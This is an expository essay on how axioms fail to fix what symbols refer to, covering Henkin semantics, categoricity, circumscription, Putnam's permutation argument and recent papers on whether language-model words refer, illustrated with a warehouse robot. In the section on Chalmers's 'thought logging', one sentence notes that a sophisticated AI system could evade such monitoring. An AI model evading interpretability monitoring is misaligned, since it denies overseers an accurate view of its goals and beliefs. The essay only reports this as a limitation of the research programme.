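Leon Henkin showed in 1950 how to recover a complete proof system without changing a single axiom. In Henkin's semantics, a structure has a domain and also a separate collection G of sets and relations on it, and "every X" means every X in G. G may leave out some sets, but it must satisfy the comprehension axioms, one for each formula φ in which R does not occur:

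∃R∀x(φ(x) ↔ R(x)).

Every set that can be defined by a formula, even one that quantifies over sets, is therefore in G. (Many presentations, including the encyclopedia's, also require axioms of choice.) A structure is full if G contains all sets and relations on the domain. Dedekind's theorem holds if only full structures are allowed. If all Henkin structures are allowed, a sentence can be proved from the axioms exactly when it is true in every Henkin structure that satisfies them, so compactness holds again and the axioms have models with extra numbers.

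Väänänen gives a theory that does this. It consists of the second-order axioms for the numbers, a name c for a number, and the axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ s(0), c ≠ s(s(0)) and so on. No full structure satisfies it, but some Henkin structure does. In that structure, the set of ordinary numbers is missing from G. Every set in G that contains 0 and is closed under successor also contains c, so the induction axiom is true.

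According to the encyclopedia, no second-order sentence can serve as an axiom that G is full. The obvious candidate, "for every X there is a Y with the same members", is true in every Henkin structure, since Y can be X itself. One can even translate the whole language into first-order logic with two sorts of objects, individuals and "sets", and a membership relation between them.

The two readings therefore make no difference to a computer, which applies the same rules to the same strings, and the rules are sound under both. A designer who replaces the first-order axioms with second-order ones can still prove more theorems, because of the comprehension axioms. *Second-Order Logic*, a dialogue by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a machine that searches for a contradiction in first-order Peano arithmetic. Second-order arithmetic can prove that this machine runs forever,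 but the first-order axioms cannot. However, for any such consistent set of axioms, there is another machine that runs forever and the axioms cannot prove that it does.

### Logics in between

A designer needs far less than the full notion of "every set" to describe clocks and routes. Several weaker additions to first-order logic are enough to fix the natural numbers, which means none of them can be compact. They differ in what else they fix and in how much a computer can do with them.

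*Transitive-closure logic* adds one operation, which turns a formula for a single step into a formula that means "by finitely many such steps". Applied to *next*, it gives *reach*. Applied to successor, it allows the axiom "every number comes from 0 by finitely many additions of 1", which can replace induction in Dedekind's theorem. The logic keeps the downward Löwenheim–Skolem property, so unlike second-order logic, it cannot fix the real numbers. It also has no complete proof system, by the argument about halting machines. But if the warehouse map is finite and known, a computer can check whether reach(a, b) is true by an ordinary search. Weak second-order logic, whose set variables range over finite sets only, has similar strengths and limits.

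*Fixed-point logics* let a designer define a relation as the smallest one that satisfies certain rules. The smallest relation with reach(x, x) for every x, and reach(x, y) whenever next(x, u) and reach(u, y), is again the intended one. Fixed points can also describe contests, such as one where a robot and a forklift take turns and the robot tries to reach a charger. The positions from which the robot can guarantee success form the smallest set that contains the charging positions and every position where the robot has a move after which all of the forklift's replies lead back into the set. On a finite map, a computer can find this set by starting with the charging positions and adding others until nothing changes. For a fixed formula, the time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the map. A complete proof system for all structures is again impossible, but some fragments are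 decidable, including the modal mu-calculus, which describes what can happen after each possible step of a system.

Another decidable language keeps the full reading of "every set" but severely limits what the designer can write. Julius Büchi proved in 1962 that a program can decide every sentence about the natural numbers that uses only successor, quantifiers over numbers, and quantifiers over sets of numbers. By representing each schedule as a set of times, the designer can write "every schedule that obeys these rules eventually turns the pump off", and the program correctly decides whether this is true of ordinary time. But the designer cannot express the sum of two arbitrary times or quantify over relations between times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the advantage of such a language disappears once it can code pairs of objects as single objects, because it then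 has the full power of second-order logic.

*Infinitary logic*, which Alfred Tarski, Dana Scott, Carol Karp and others developed from the 1950s, permits infinitely long sentences. In the version called L_{ω₁ω}, a sentence may join countably many parts with "and" or "or". The axiom

∀x(x = 0 or x = 1 or x = 2 or …)

excludes c directly. By a theorem of Scott's, a single sentence can distinguish any countable structure with a countable vocabulary from all other countable structures, up to isomorphism. This logic even has a complete proof system, but the proofs can be infinitely long. A computer could store a short program that prints the parts of the axiom one by one, but it could not finish checking a proof with a separate step for each part. The three dots also stand for "and so on through the ordinary numbers", so anyone who reads the axiom as intended already has the concept it is supposed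 to fix.

*Logic programming* excludes unwanted objects more simply. Its basic programs consist of facts and if–then rules without negation. Maarten van Emden and Robert Kowalski showed in 1976 that each such program has a least structure. The domain of this structure consists of the expressions built from the program's names and function symbols, with different expressions counting as different things. A fact is true in the structure only if it follows from the program. For the program "0 is a number, and s(x) is a number if x is", the numbers in the least structure are exactly 0, s(0), s(s(0)) and so on.

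With the first three shelf axioms, the least structure has exactly three objects and three *left_of* pairs. The answer to "is everything a, b or c?" is therefore "yes", although the axioms don't imply this in ordinary logic. If the designer forgot a fourth shelf, the answer is wrong. Datalog has no function symbols, so its domain is finite and every query terminates. With function symbols, a program can eventually derive every true basic fact, but it may search forever for a false one, and no procedure confirms every true statement of the form "this never happens". If the rules contain negation, a program may have several equally good minimal structures or none.

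*Circumscription*, which John McCarthy introduced in 1980, applies the idea of minimality to ordinary axioms, without requiring every object to have a name. If A(P) is a set of axioms (joined into one sentence) about a predicate P, circumscribing P gives

A(P) ∧ ¬∃p(A(p) ∧ p ⊂ P),

where p ⊂ P means that p is true of only some of the things P is true of. The second part rules out any smaller predicate that would also satisfy the axioms. McCarthy wanted this for default reasoning. Suppose a forklift starts when someone turns the key, unless the forklift is abnormal. Circumscribing *abnormal* yields the conclusion that forklift 7 will start. If the designer adds that forklift 7 has a flat battery and that a flat battery makes a forklift abnormal, the conclusion no longer follows.

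Circumscribing *number* in the axioms "0 is a number" and "the successor of a number is a number" is equivalent to second-order induction. With the two successor axioms, it fixes the numbers up to isomorphism. As with second-order logic, no program can in general list all the consequences of circumscription. The consequences are decidable if the axioms are propositional, with no names or quantifiers, and in some other cases the circumscription reduces to a first-order formula.

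Minimizing a predicate can also make consistent axioms inconsistent. Suppose the axioms are that an alarm sounds at some time and that, whenever it sounds at one time, it sounds at the next. Circumscribing *sounds* requires the set of times at which the alarm sounds to be minimal. But however late the alarm starts, starting one moment later would also satisfy the axioms, so no minimal set exists and the circumscribed axioms are inconsistent.

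### Yudkowsky and Landsburg on "all sets"

Dedekind's theorem gives second-order axioms a unique structure only if "every set" really means every set. Yudkowsky relied on this in *Logical Pinpointing*, an essay on how axioms can single out the numbers. The economist Steven Landsburg replied in *Accounting for Numbers* (2012), granting that second-order arithmetic has just one structure but denying that this explains what numbers are. Yudkowsky had wanted to get the meaning of the sentences from their consequences, but working out all the second-order consequences requires already understanding what the sentences mean. Landsburg says that in second-order logic "meaning comes first", in a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the reply. Using second-order logic only replaces the problem of accounting for numbers with the problem of accounting for sets. Landsburg had already dismissed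 the second-order route as "entirely unsatisfactory" in *That Does Not Compute* (2012).

Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Second-Order Logic*, concedes much of this. One speaker explains that the logic's supposed power comes from taking it on faith that "all properties" covers all of them. The other speaker uses physics to argue for second-order logic. Someone watching a machine that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic should expect never to see it halt, because it could halt only at a non-standard time and people experience only standard ones. The first speaker answers that first-order set theory also proves that this machine never halts. But one can then build a machine that searches for a contradiction in set theory, and predicting its behaviour takes a still stronger theory. The second speaker argues that anyone who keeps moving to stronger theories must have assumed all along that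 time is standard.

This is a good argument that people mean something by "standard time" that no single first-order theory captures. It does not show that a machine would mean the same thing if its designers gave it second-order axioms. The first speaker asks what difference second-order notation would make to an AI, since it can be translated into two-sorted first-order logic. The answer is that an AI could learn induction as one compact hypothesis, instead of an infinite list of axioms that would look like a coincidence. That advantage is small, because a short program can print the whole list. A learner that measures simplicity by program length would therefore not give the list a low probability.

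Button develops the objection about sets into a regress. To explain how a formal theory fixes the concept of number, a defender of the full semantics needs the concept of all subsets of a collection. People are not born with that general concept any more than with the concept of number, and Button holds that they fully acquire mathematical concepts of this kind only by mastering a theory. The theory of subsets has Henkin readings too, so it needs its own intended reading, which requires a further theory, and so on without end. (This is a version of Putnam's "just more theory" reply.)

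In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter defends a more modest use for the axiom. Suppose one person proves that 0 is turquoise and that x + 1 is turquoise whenever x is, and concludes that all numbers are turquoise. Another person objects that this covers only the "small" numbers. The first can reply that the meaning of "number" rules out such an initial segment, whatever property defines it. People who agree about which properties exist must then agree about the numbers. Another commenter answers that this only hides the ambiguity, because different models of set theory contain different sets of numbers.

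### Proving the isomorphism inside the theory

Internal categoricity is a more exact form of the modest defence. Dedekind's proof never has to mention full structures. It defines the relation F by a formula, so comprehension guarantees that F exists, and otherwise it uses only the axioms and ordinary rules of inference. One can therefore write the theorem as a sentence of second-order logic and prove it there:

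⊢ (PA(N₁, s₁) ∧ PA(N₂, s₂)) → ∃F Iso(F, N₁, s₁, N₂, s₂).

PA(N, s) is the conjunction of the second-order axioms for numbers N with successor s, Iso means that F is an isomorphism, and ⊢ means that the sentence has a proof. Button and Walsh's *Structure and Categoricity* (2015) credits the idea to Charles Parsons and contrasts it with Dedekind's "external" theorem, which is about structures and what is true in them. The internal version does not require an account of what "every set" ranges over, so Button's regress does not arise.

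Lean, for example, is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions and proofs and whose core checks every step. Its language can quantify over all properties of the objects of a given type, so a user can define a "number system" as a type with a zero, a successor function, the two successor axioms, and induction for every property. The user can then follow Dedekind's argument to prove that any two number systems are isomorphic. Lean checks the proof as a finite text, without first being given a collection of all subsets. This particular inference therefore does not depend on meaning, though Landsburg is right that second-order consequence does.

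Button draws a further conclusion about two people, Solange and Tristan, who have each learned the axioms with their own words for "number" and "successor". Solange asserts Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and Tristan denies it. For any arithmetical sentence φ, the logic proves

∀N∀s(PA(N, s) → φ) ∨ ∀N∀s(PA(N, s) → ¬φ).

If both halves were false, φ would be false in one number system and true in another. This is impossible because the two systems are isomorphic. Solange therefore cannot say that the conjecture is true of her numbers and false of Tristan's. If they share a logical language, one of them is wrong. The theorem does not show which one, because "φ everywhere or ¬φ everywhere" can be proved without proving either half.

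The guarantee covers only number systems that can be described together in the same language. The exact condition, stated in *Second Order Logic or Set Theory?* (Väänänen, 2012), is that the two systems must have a common expansion, a single Henkin structure that contains both and satisfies the comprehension axioms. If one Henkin structure has only ordinary numbers and another has extra ones, the number systems within each structure are isomorphic to one another but not to those in the other structure. Lean's rules likewise have interpretations in which the built-in type of natural numbers contains extra elements. Under such an interpretation, every other number system contains corresponding extra elements, and the isomorphism theorem is still true.

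Maddy and Väänänen's *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments* (2022) quotes Button and Walsh's admission that no internal result can show that a theory determines a unique structure, even up to isomorphism. In *Tracing Internal Categoricity* (2020), Väänänen extends internal categoricity to first-order arithmetic, where any two structures that the theory can describe together are also isomorphic. Second-order notation therefore matters less than the willingness to apply induction to predicates about someone else's numbers, which is close to Gaifman's open-ended commitment.

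Button answers the fear of being "trapped" in a non-standard structure. Set theory proves that every structure's domain leaves something out. If I understand which structure I am supposed to be trapped in, I can talk about the things it leaves out, so I am not trapped in it. This may reassure a person who already speaks a language, but an engineer with a machine has a different problem. The theorem ensures that the engineer's numbers and the machine's have the same structure if the engineer and the machine share a logical language. Button admits to having no guarantee that even Solange and Tristan share one, and the engineer does not yet know whether the machine's symbols mean what the engineer's do.

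Internal categoricity also leaves open which objects the numbers are. Button welcomes this and holds that it is indeterminate whether the number 2 is Julius Caesar.

### Why the reversed shelves remain

For shelves, it matters a great deal which objects the names refer to, and all these logics have the same limit here. If h is an isomorphism from structure A to structure B, then a formula is true of some objects in A exactly when it is true of the corresponding objects in B. The proof is by induction on how formulas are built.

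- For a basic formula such as left_of(x, y), this is what "isomorphism" means.
- If it holds for φ and ψ, it holds for "not φ" and for "φ and ψ". It also holds for an "and" or an "or" with infinitely many parts.
- If some object d in A makes φ true, then h(d) makes it true in B. The converse holds because every object in B corresponds to one in A.
- If some set P of objects in A makes φ true, then the set of all h(d) with d in P makes it true in B, and the converse holds again. The same applies to relations. For a Henkin structure, h has to carry the collection G along as well.
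- If finitely many steps lead from d to e in A, the corresponding steps lead from h(d) to h(e) in B, so transitive closure is covered. For fixed points and circumscription, h turns smaller relations into smaller relations, so it turns a smallest or minimal one into a smallest or minimal one.

Let A be the designer's interpretation and B the reversed one, from the first two rows of the shelf table. Let h swap the left and right shelves and leave the middle one alone. Then h maps the shelf each name refers to in A to the shelf it refers to in B, and maps the three pairs in A to the three pairs in B. So h is an isomorphism, and every sentence true in A is also true in B.

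The proof also covers added vocabulary such as *nearest_door*. If a new predicate is true of certain shelves in A, we can make it true of exactly the corresponding shelves in B, and h is still an isomorphism. New names and functions work the same way.

Logic programming does not fix the intended meaning either. A logic program has a unique least structure, but the objects in it are the expressions "a", "b" and "c" themselves. Someone still has to assign them to shelves, and all six assignments in the shelf table fit the program equally well. No other logic would help, since Lindström's definition requires every logic to treat isomorphic structures alike. A categorical theory is enough for a mathematician studying the natural numbers, because any objects in the right order will do. In the warehouse it matters which shelf each name refers to, and a categorical theory does not settle that, so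 the solvent can still end up on the wrong shelf.

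## Philosophical arguments about what ties symbols to things

Axioms fix at most the structure of what they describe, so something else has to connect the name c with one particular shelf. Philosophers have argued since the 1920s about what that could be. Most of them were writing about human language and scientific theories, not computers.

### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that people know the qualities of their own sensations but only the structure of whatever causes them. For example, someone who hears notes of different pitches can infer that the physical stimuli vary in some property whose order corresponds to the order of the pitches, but can know nothing more about that property. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman showed that knowing only the structure of the causes means knowing almost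 nothing about them.

For Newman, two systems have the same structure if they are isomorphic. A chart with a dot for each person and a line between acquaintances has the same structure as the group it maps, although being joined by a line is nothing like being acquainted. Now suppose that all anyone knows about the world has this form:

There is a relation R such that the world has structure W with respect to R.

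Suppose a collection has as many members as W has places. We can pair the members with the places in any way and let R hold between two members exactly when W relates their places. R exists because Russell himself counted any set of pairs as a relation. The statement is therefore true of every collection of the right size, and we learn from it only the number of objects.

The sentence "Some relation puts the three shelves in a row" would still be true if the shelves were stacked or in three different cities, but "The shelves stand in a row from left to right" would be false.

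To say more, Russell had to identify R. Newman took R to be "causal continuity", which links events that are close together in the causal order. If that phrase is only a label for whatever relation has structure W, it adds nothing. But if people know something about causal continuity itself, they know more than structure, and Russell had denied that they do. One could also insist that R be a real relation and not one made up to fit. Newman thought that anyone using this defence would have to separate important relations from trivial ones, and Grattan-Guinness quotes him as saying it would be absurd to count importance among the basic qualities of the world.

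Russell's letter of April 1928 is usually read as accepting the criticism, but Landini (2018) argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that the word "not" is missing from the letter's text.

### Putnam's two arguments

Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, extended the difficulty to all of language. He argued against a kind of realism on which words correspond to things that exist independently of minds, so that even the best possible theory might be false. He allowed the realist two ways of fixing what words mean, through the sentences speakers accept and through the observations and measurements they make.

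The *Löwenheim–Skolem argument* goes as follows:

1. Write down everything people believe, or an ideal science, in first-order sentences.
2. Add all the measurements anyone could make. Putnam generously allows a countable infinity of physical magnitudes, each with an exact value at every point of space and time that has rational coordinates.
3. Suppose the intended structure exists. By the downward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, we can discard all but countably many of its objects without changing the truth of any sentence or the value of any measurement.
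4. In the smaller structure, as Skolem had noticed, "uncountable" does not have its intended meaning.
5. If only accepted sentences and measurements fix meaning, nothing makes the larger structure the intended one.

This argument removes some objects but doesn't change which of the remaining ones each predicate is true of. We can also choose to keep every cat and every shelf, since there are only finitely many. The argument is therefore mainly a problem for people who talk about infinite sets.

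The *permutation argument* affects every word:

1. Start with the intended structure.
2. Choose a permutation π of its objects. This is a rule that sends each object to an object, never sends two to the same one, leaves none out, and moves at least one.
3. If a name stood for d, let it stand for π(d). If a predicate was true of d, let it be true of π(d), and treat predicates with several places the same way.
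4. π is now an isomorphism from the old structure to the new one so, as with the reversed shelves, no sentence in any logic can tell the two interpretations apart.

Suppose π swaps Tom, a cat, with Rex, a dog, and pairs off all the other cats and dogs in the same way. "Cat" is now true of dogs. If Tom is asleep on the mat while Rex runs around the park, "asleep on the mat" is now true of Rex. "A cat is asleep on the mat" is still true, because both "cat" and "asleep on the mat" are true of Rex.

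Whether someone could notice the problem by looking at Rex depends on what observation can fix. In one version of the argument, Putnam assumes that observation fixes which visible things are red, or hard, or touching each other. This mostly settles what words for visible things refer to, but not what words for unobservable things, such as "electron", refer to. In another version, the only data are sensations. A permutation can exchange the cats and dogs that cause the sensations without changing the sensations themselves, so the theory predicts every sensation correctly under both interpretations.

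Giving whole sentences the right truth value in every possible world, not just the actual one, does not determine what their words refer to. *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (Abbott and Hauser, 1995) summarizes a later example of Putnam's that shows this. Let "cat\*" and "mat\*" refer to cherries and trees in any world where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree. Let them refer to cats and mats where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree. In all other worlds, let them refer to things that make "A cat\* is on a mat\*" false. This sentence is then true in exactly the same worlds as "A cat is on a mat", even though in some of those worlds its words refer to cherries and trees.

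### "Just more theory"

The natural answer is that cats are connected to people's use of the word "cat" in a way that dogs aren't. Saul Kripke and Putnam had already argued that a name refers to whatever someone originally gave it to, provided that each later speaker intends to use it as earlier speakers did. As Putnam points out, this explains how speakers pass a name on, but not how the person who gave the name singled anything out. Gareth Evans proposed that a term refers to the dominant source of the beliefs that contain it. But textbooks may well be the dominant source of most people's beliefs about electrons, so Evans also restricted the kinds of causal chain that count.

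Putnam objects that stating any such account just adds more theory. Suppose we add the sentence "'Cat' refers to whatever causes people to say 'cat'." The permutation reinterprets "causes" along with everything else, so "causes" relates Rex to the utterances that Tom really causes. The added sentence is true under the swapped interpretation, so it does not rule it out. It would help only if "causes" already referred to causation, which Putnam says would take "metaphysical glue".

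A causal theorist can answer that the sentence was never meant to do the work. It is easy to confuse two requirements on an interpretation:

- It must make the sentence "'Cat' refers to whatever causes people to say 'cat'" true.
- It must assign to "cat" the things that cause people to say "cat".

The swapped interpretation makes the sentence true, but it assigns dogs to "cat", and dogs don't cause people to say "cat". So the requirement about the things themselves excludes it.

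Putnam thinks this amounts to hoping that the world will choose an interpretation for us: "We interpret our languages or nothing does." He can also ask what makes the word "causation" in the theorist's answer refer to causation. But reference could depend on causation even if nobody had a word for it, just as a thermometer's reading would still depend on temperature. The causal theorist is proposing a fact about how words work, and does not first have to prove that the words in the proposal have the right meanings.

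Putnam's own solution is open to much the same question. He holds that understanding a language means knowing how to use it, including how to verify its sentences, and that "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can." On this view, the swapped interpretation is wrong simply because we do not intend "cat" to refer to dogs. A realist can say this too, and a sceptic could ask either of them what "intend" refers to. Putnam answers that the question arises only if we first imagine a language with all its use in place and then ask which structure it is about. That is a reason to prefer his account of understanding, but it does not show that the causal account is false.

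So the permutation argument does not refute causal theories, but they still have to explain which part of a causal chain a word refers to. The chain from a cat to the word "cat" includes reflected light, activity in the retina and perhaps a picture book. Causal theories also cannot explain reference to sets and numbers, which do not cause anything, so the Löwenheim–Skolem argument needs a different answer.

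### Lewis on natural properties

David Lewis proposed in 1984 that features of the world itself make some interpretations better than others. In a passage that Abbott and Hauser quote, Lewis writes that most things and classes are "miscellaneous, gerrymandered, ill-demarcated". A few have boundaries that follow objective similarities and differences, and only these are eligible to be what words refer to. Eligibility comes in degrees, so some indeterminacy remains.

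This rules out "cat\*", which stands for cherries in one world and cats in another. It also counts against swapping cats and dogs, even though dogs are as natural a class as cats. Under the swap, "asleep on the mat" applies to animals that have nothing in common except that the animals they are swapped with are asleep on the mat, so the interpretation as a whole is much less natural than the intended one.

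Putnam could again reply that a sentence about naturalness is just more theory. Lewis can answer as the causal theorist does, that the constraint is naturalness itself, not the sentence about it. Lewis in effect accepts what Newman found absurd, that some relations are special independently of anyone's interests. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, but permutation arguments do not refute it.

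In the three-shelf example, naturalness counts against readings on which *left_of* matches no everyday relation. It does not exclude the reading that reverses the whole row and sends the solvent to the wrong shelf, because "is to the right of" is exactly as natural as "is to the left of". A causal tie between the name a and the left-hand shelf does exclude that reading. But *left_of* could still mean "holds less than" if the weight on the shelves happens to increase in the order left, right, middle. Tying b to the middle shelf as well removes this reading.

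### Bays's dilemma

Timothy Bays questioned the mathematics instead. Button, in *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments*, sets out the objection and replies to it. Putnam has to construct the unintended structures within some mathematical theory. Call that theory T₁ and the realist's own theory T₀. If T₁ is the stronger of the two, the realist has two ways out:

- *Rejection.* The realist does not accept T₁, and so need not accept that the unintended structures exist.
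- *Nonchalance.* The realist accepts T₁ but does not care about the structures. They satisfy T₀, but the realist now believes T₀ and T₁ together, and Putnam has not produced an unintended structure for the combination.

The dilemma is effective against another argument in Putnam's paper, which concerns V = L, the axiom that every set can be obtained by a certain procedure of step-by-step definition. ZF, the usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, neither proves nor refutes V = L. If someone tossed a perfectly random coin forever and recorded which tosses landed heads, the record could be a set that the procedure never yields, which would seem to be evidence against V = L. Putnam claimed that, whatever the record, some structure contains it and satisfies both ZF and V = L.

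Bays and others found a mistake in the proof. The downward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem covers only structures whose domains are sets, but the proof applies it to the collection of all sets that the procedure yields, which is too large to be a set. Assuming that an inaccessible cardinal exists can repair the proof. But ZF does not prove this assumption, so a realist who believes only ZF can reject it, or accept it and remain untroubled.

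Button shows that the two main arguments escape this objection. The Löwenheim–Skolem argument needs only the conditional that if a theory is consistent, it is true in some structure whose objects are the natural numbers. Proving this takes a theory much weaker than anything a realist about mathematics is likely to believe. Suppose the realist believes a theory T₀. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the realist cannot prove within T₀ that T₀ is consistent. But the realist believes that T₀ is true, and a true theory is consistent, so the realist has to accept that T₀ is also true in an unintended structure. Moving to a stronger theory, such as T₀ plus the statement that T₀ is consistent, does not help, because the same conditional applies to it.

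The permutation argument needs even less, since it starts from the world, a structure the realist already believes in. No new axiom can exclude the permuted structure, whereas a set theorist can exclude Putnam's V = L structures by adopting the axiom V ≠ L.

Button argues that a realist who refuses to discuss structures except within some formal theory gives up realism, because realism is supposed to be a view about how theories relate to something outside them.

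Button's defence establishes that the unintended structures exist, but Button leaves open whether anything makes them unintended. The answers from causation and naturalness therefore survive Putnam's arguments, while Bays's survives only in the case of V = L. Causation and naturalness work better together than alone for shelves and cats, but only naturalness is available for sets, and it is far from obvious which structure for set theory is the most natural.

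### Whether language models' words refer

Putnam had already raised the problem for computers. Some psychologists held that the brain is a computer that represents the world in an internal language, "mentalese". A program's instructions concern only what is inside the computer, so Putnam asks how the predicates of mentalese come to apply to things outside it if understanding the language is just following the program.

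Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, consider the same question for language models that receive only text. They compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. In the first, ants crawling through sand happen to leave tracks in the shape of the sentence, and the tracks mean nothing. In the second, a student named Luke sends the sentence in a text message. His message is false, because Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but it is still about Peano, so Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano.

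Luke may have read only one sentence about Peano, which was false. He couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, and his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better. His use of the name "Peano" still refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still refer to beeches because they defer to experts.

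The strings in a language model's input have histories that connect them to things, and those histories can fix reference even for someone who knows nothing about them. It is therefore a mistake to argue that a language model cannot refer because its input is only strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that whether a model can refer depends on whether it belongs to the speech community, which they do not claim to have settled. A speaker may at least need an implicit intention to use words as the community does, and they leave open whether a language model can have one. But they warn against asking more of language models than of children, who refer successfully without any clear idea of a speech community.

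Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that intentions are necessary for meaning and that language models lack them. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they naturally take Sita to mean the baseball bat, which would make the sentence true. But most people would judge that Sita said something false, so Sita's intention must have determined what "bat" meant. The same goes for words that aren't ambiguous in English, because any string of letters could mean something else in another language, and the speaker's intentions determine which language's conventions apply.

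These intentions need not be conscious. For Sita to have one, it is enough that a concept of the animal, and not of the sports equipment, leads her to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why nothing in a language model plays this role:

- Before processing, software breaks text into frequent fragments that need not be units of meaning.
- The network represents "bat" with the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about.
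- The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it encodes that its input is language.
- Training teaches the network to predict fragments of text, not to communicate.

The point about "bat" is weak because it is true only of the vector that enters the network. Each layer then combines that vector with information from the surrounding words, so the later vectors for "bat" differ between a sentence about caves and one about baseball. However, distinguishing the two uses is not enough to refer to animals or sports equipment, and the other considerations are about reference.

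Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reply to the appeal to a speech community. They agree that a speaker can borrow a word's reference without knowing much about the referent, but point out that Kripke required the borrower to intend to use the word as others do. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to my pet aardvark, my word does not refer to the emperor, even though I learned it from people who were talking about him.

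Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever explain reference without appealing to intentions. On their theory, which is like Evans's, a name in a language model's output can refer to the dominant causal source of the relevant training data. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of the data, the theory implies that a chatbot telling a bank customer named Muhammad about a credit score is talking about the boxer. This is a good objection to using the training data alone, but a causal theorist could also take the current conversation into account.

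According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the outputs seem meaningful because readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote them, and so give them an "ersatz" meaning. Readers can still learn a great deal this way. A photocopy of a book, by contrast, does have meaning, but only because the copier preserves what the author wrote.

They also imagine a community whose language, English\*, has the same grammar as English but a very different interpretation. If English\* text had the same statistical properties as English text, a language model trained on it would plausibly end up with the same weights. Hattiangadi and Schoubye take this to show that the network is not sensitive to meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept the example and draw the opposite conclusion, since on their view people on two planets can be in the same state of mind and still refer to different liquids by "water". Both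 sides must therefore agree that the weights alone do not determine what the words refer to, but they disagree about whether the weights and the history of the words together do.

### Chalmers on attributing beliefs and goals

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, focuses more on internal states than on words. A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, wanting or being 80 per cent confident that something is the case. Knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough to identify its attitudes. "Kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have one as its goal.

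Chalmers does not assume that AI systems have minds. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal, and he counts states like these as "generalized" propositional attitudes.

The long-term aim is "thought logging", in which a program would take a full description of an AI system's computations and relevant facts about its environment, and list the system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Lewis described a similar project in 1974, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all those facts about a human brain, but engineers can have nearly all the computational facts about an AI system.

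Even complete facts about a system's computations do not give its attitudes without a theory of what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. Such a theory has to restrict how states are matched with contents, because with no restrictions a researcher can map any algorithm onto any network. Chalmers finds two conditions in many of the existing theories:

- *Information.* A state represents cats if it correlates with cats under the right conditions, for example in training.
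- *Use.* A state represents cats if it leads to processing and behaviour directed at cats.

Theories that tie symbols to things through information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts like addition or democracy. Theories based on use handle abstract concepts better but often leave several interpretations open. Many theories therefore combine the two, though none is close to complete.

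These conditions apply to the states themselves, not to sentences about them, so they rule out swapping cats and dogs in the same way as the causal theory. They also share its difficulty in distinguishing between things that occur together. If a warehouse always keeps its heaviest goods on the right-hand shelf, a state in the robot that correlates with that shelf also correlates with heavy goods. If someone moves the goods, the robot's behaviour may show which of the two the state represents.

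Chalmers suggests that when facts about the environment are hard to obtain, an interpreter could fall back on "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside the system. The log might then contain "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". This would often be enough to explain what a system does, but not enough for the rule about solvent. Two robots could have the same internal state, and so the same narrow content, but put the solvent on different shelves because one has its camera and arm connected in mirror image.

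Chalmers also accepts that thought logging would not guarantee safety, since a sophisticated system could find ways to evade it.

### What a designer would have to supply

Suppose a designer has written complete axioms for the three shelves and wants c to mean the right-hand one.

Newman's objection implies that the designer must identify at least one relation by something other than its structure. A person can identify "is to the left of" by looking at the shelves. Adding another axiom about *left_of* would not be enough, because it too would describe only structure.

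A causal theorist would tell the designer to build a causal connection between the symbol c and the right-hand shelf, for example with a camera and software that make c respond to the shelf. Adding an axiom that describes this connection would not create it. The designer also has to make sure that c responds to the shelf itself and not to something that accompanies it, such as a label that a worker could move.

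Lewis's naturalness gives the designer a reason to use predicates for natural properties, because rival interpretations are then less natural than the intended one. The designer cannot build naturalness itself into the system. If a rival is equally natural, such as "is to the right of", only something like the camera can exclude it.

On Putnam's view, the designer would have to give the system the right use of c, including people's procedures for checking whether something is on that shelf. In practice this may require the same camera. If the system's use of c matched people's use completely, Putnam would see no further question about what c refers to, but a realist could still say that it refers to the wrong thing.

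For a language model's words to refer to things, Mandelkern and Linzen's account requires that the model be trained on text in which people used the words to refer, and that it belong to a community that uses them that way. The model may also need an implicit intention to conform to that use. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, more text of the same kind would not help. The model would need internal concepts of shelves and solvent, and those concepts would have to lead it to produce the words.

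Chalmers's programme requires a theory of content, access to the system's computations, and facts about the warehouse. With all three, the designer could find out which shelf c stands for. If it stood for the wrong shelf, the designer would still have to change the system or its connections to the warehouse.

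## Experience with hand-written ontologies and specifications

People who write world-models by hand have dealt with unintended interpretations for decades. Most tried to rule them out by adding axioms, and their experience shows how well this works in practice.

### Hayes and his critics

In "The Naive Physics Manifesto" (1978), Patrick Hayes proposed that AI researchers write down, in first-order logic or an extension of it, what people know about the everyday physical world. The theory would cover liquids, support, containers, movement and much else. Hayes wanted the axioms finished before anyone built a program to use them, because the compromises that make a program run can spoil a representation without anyone noticing.

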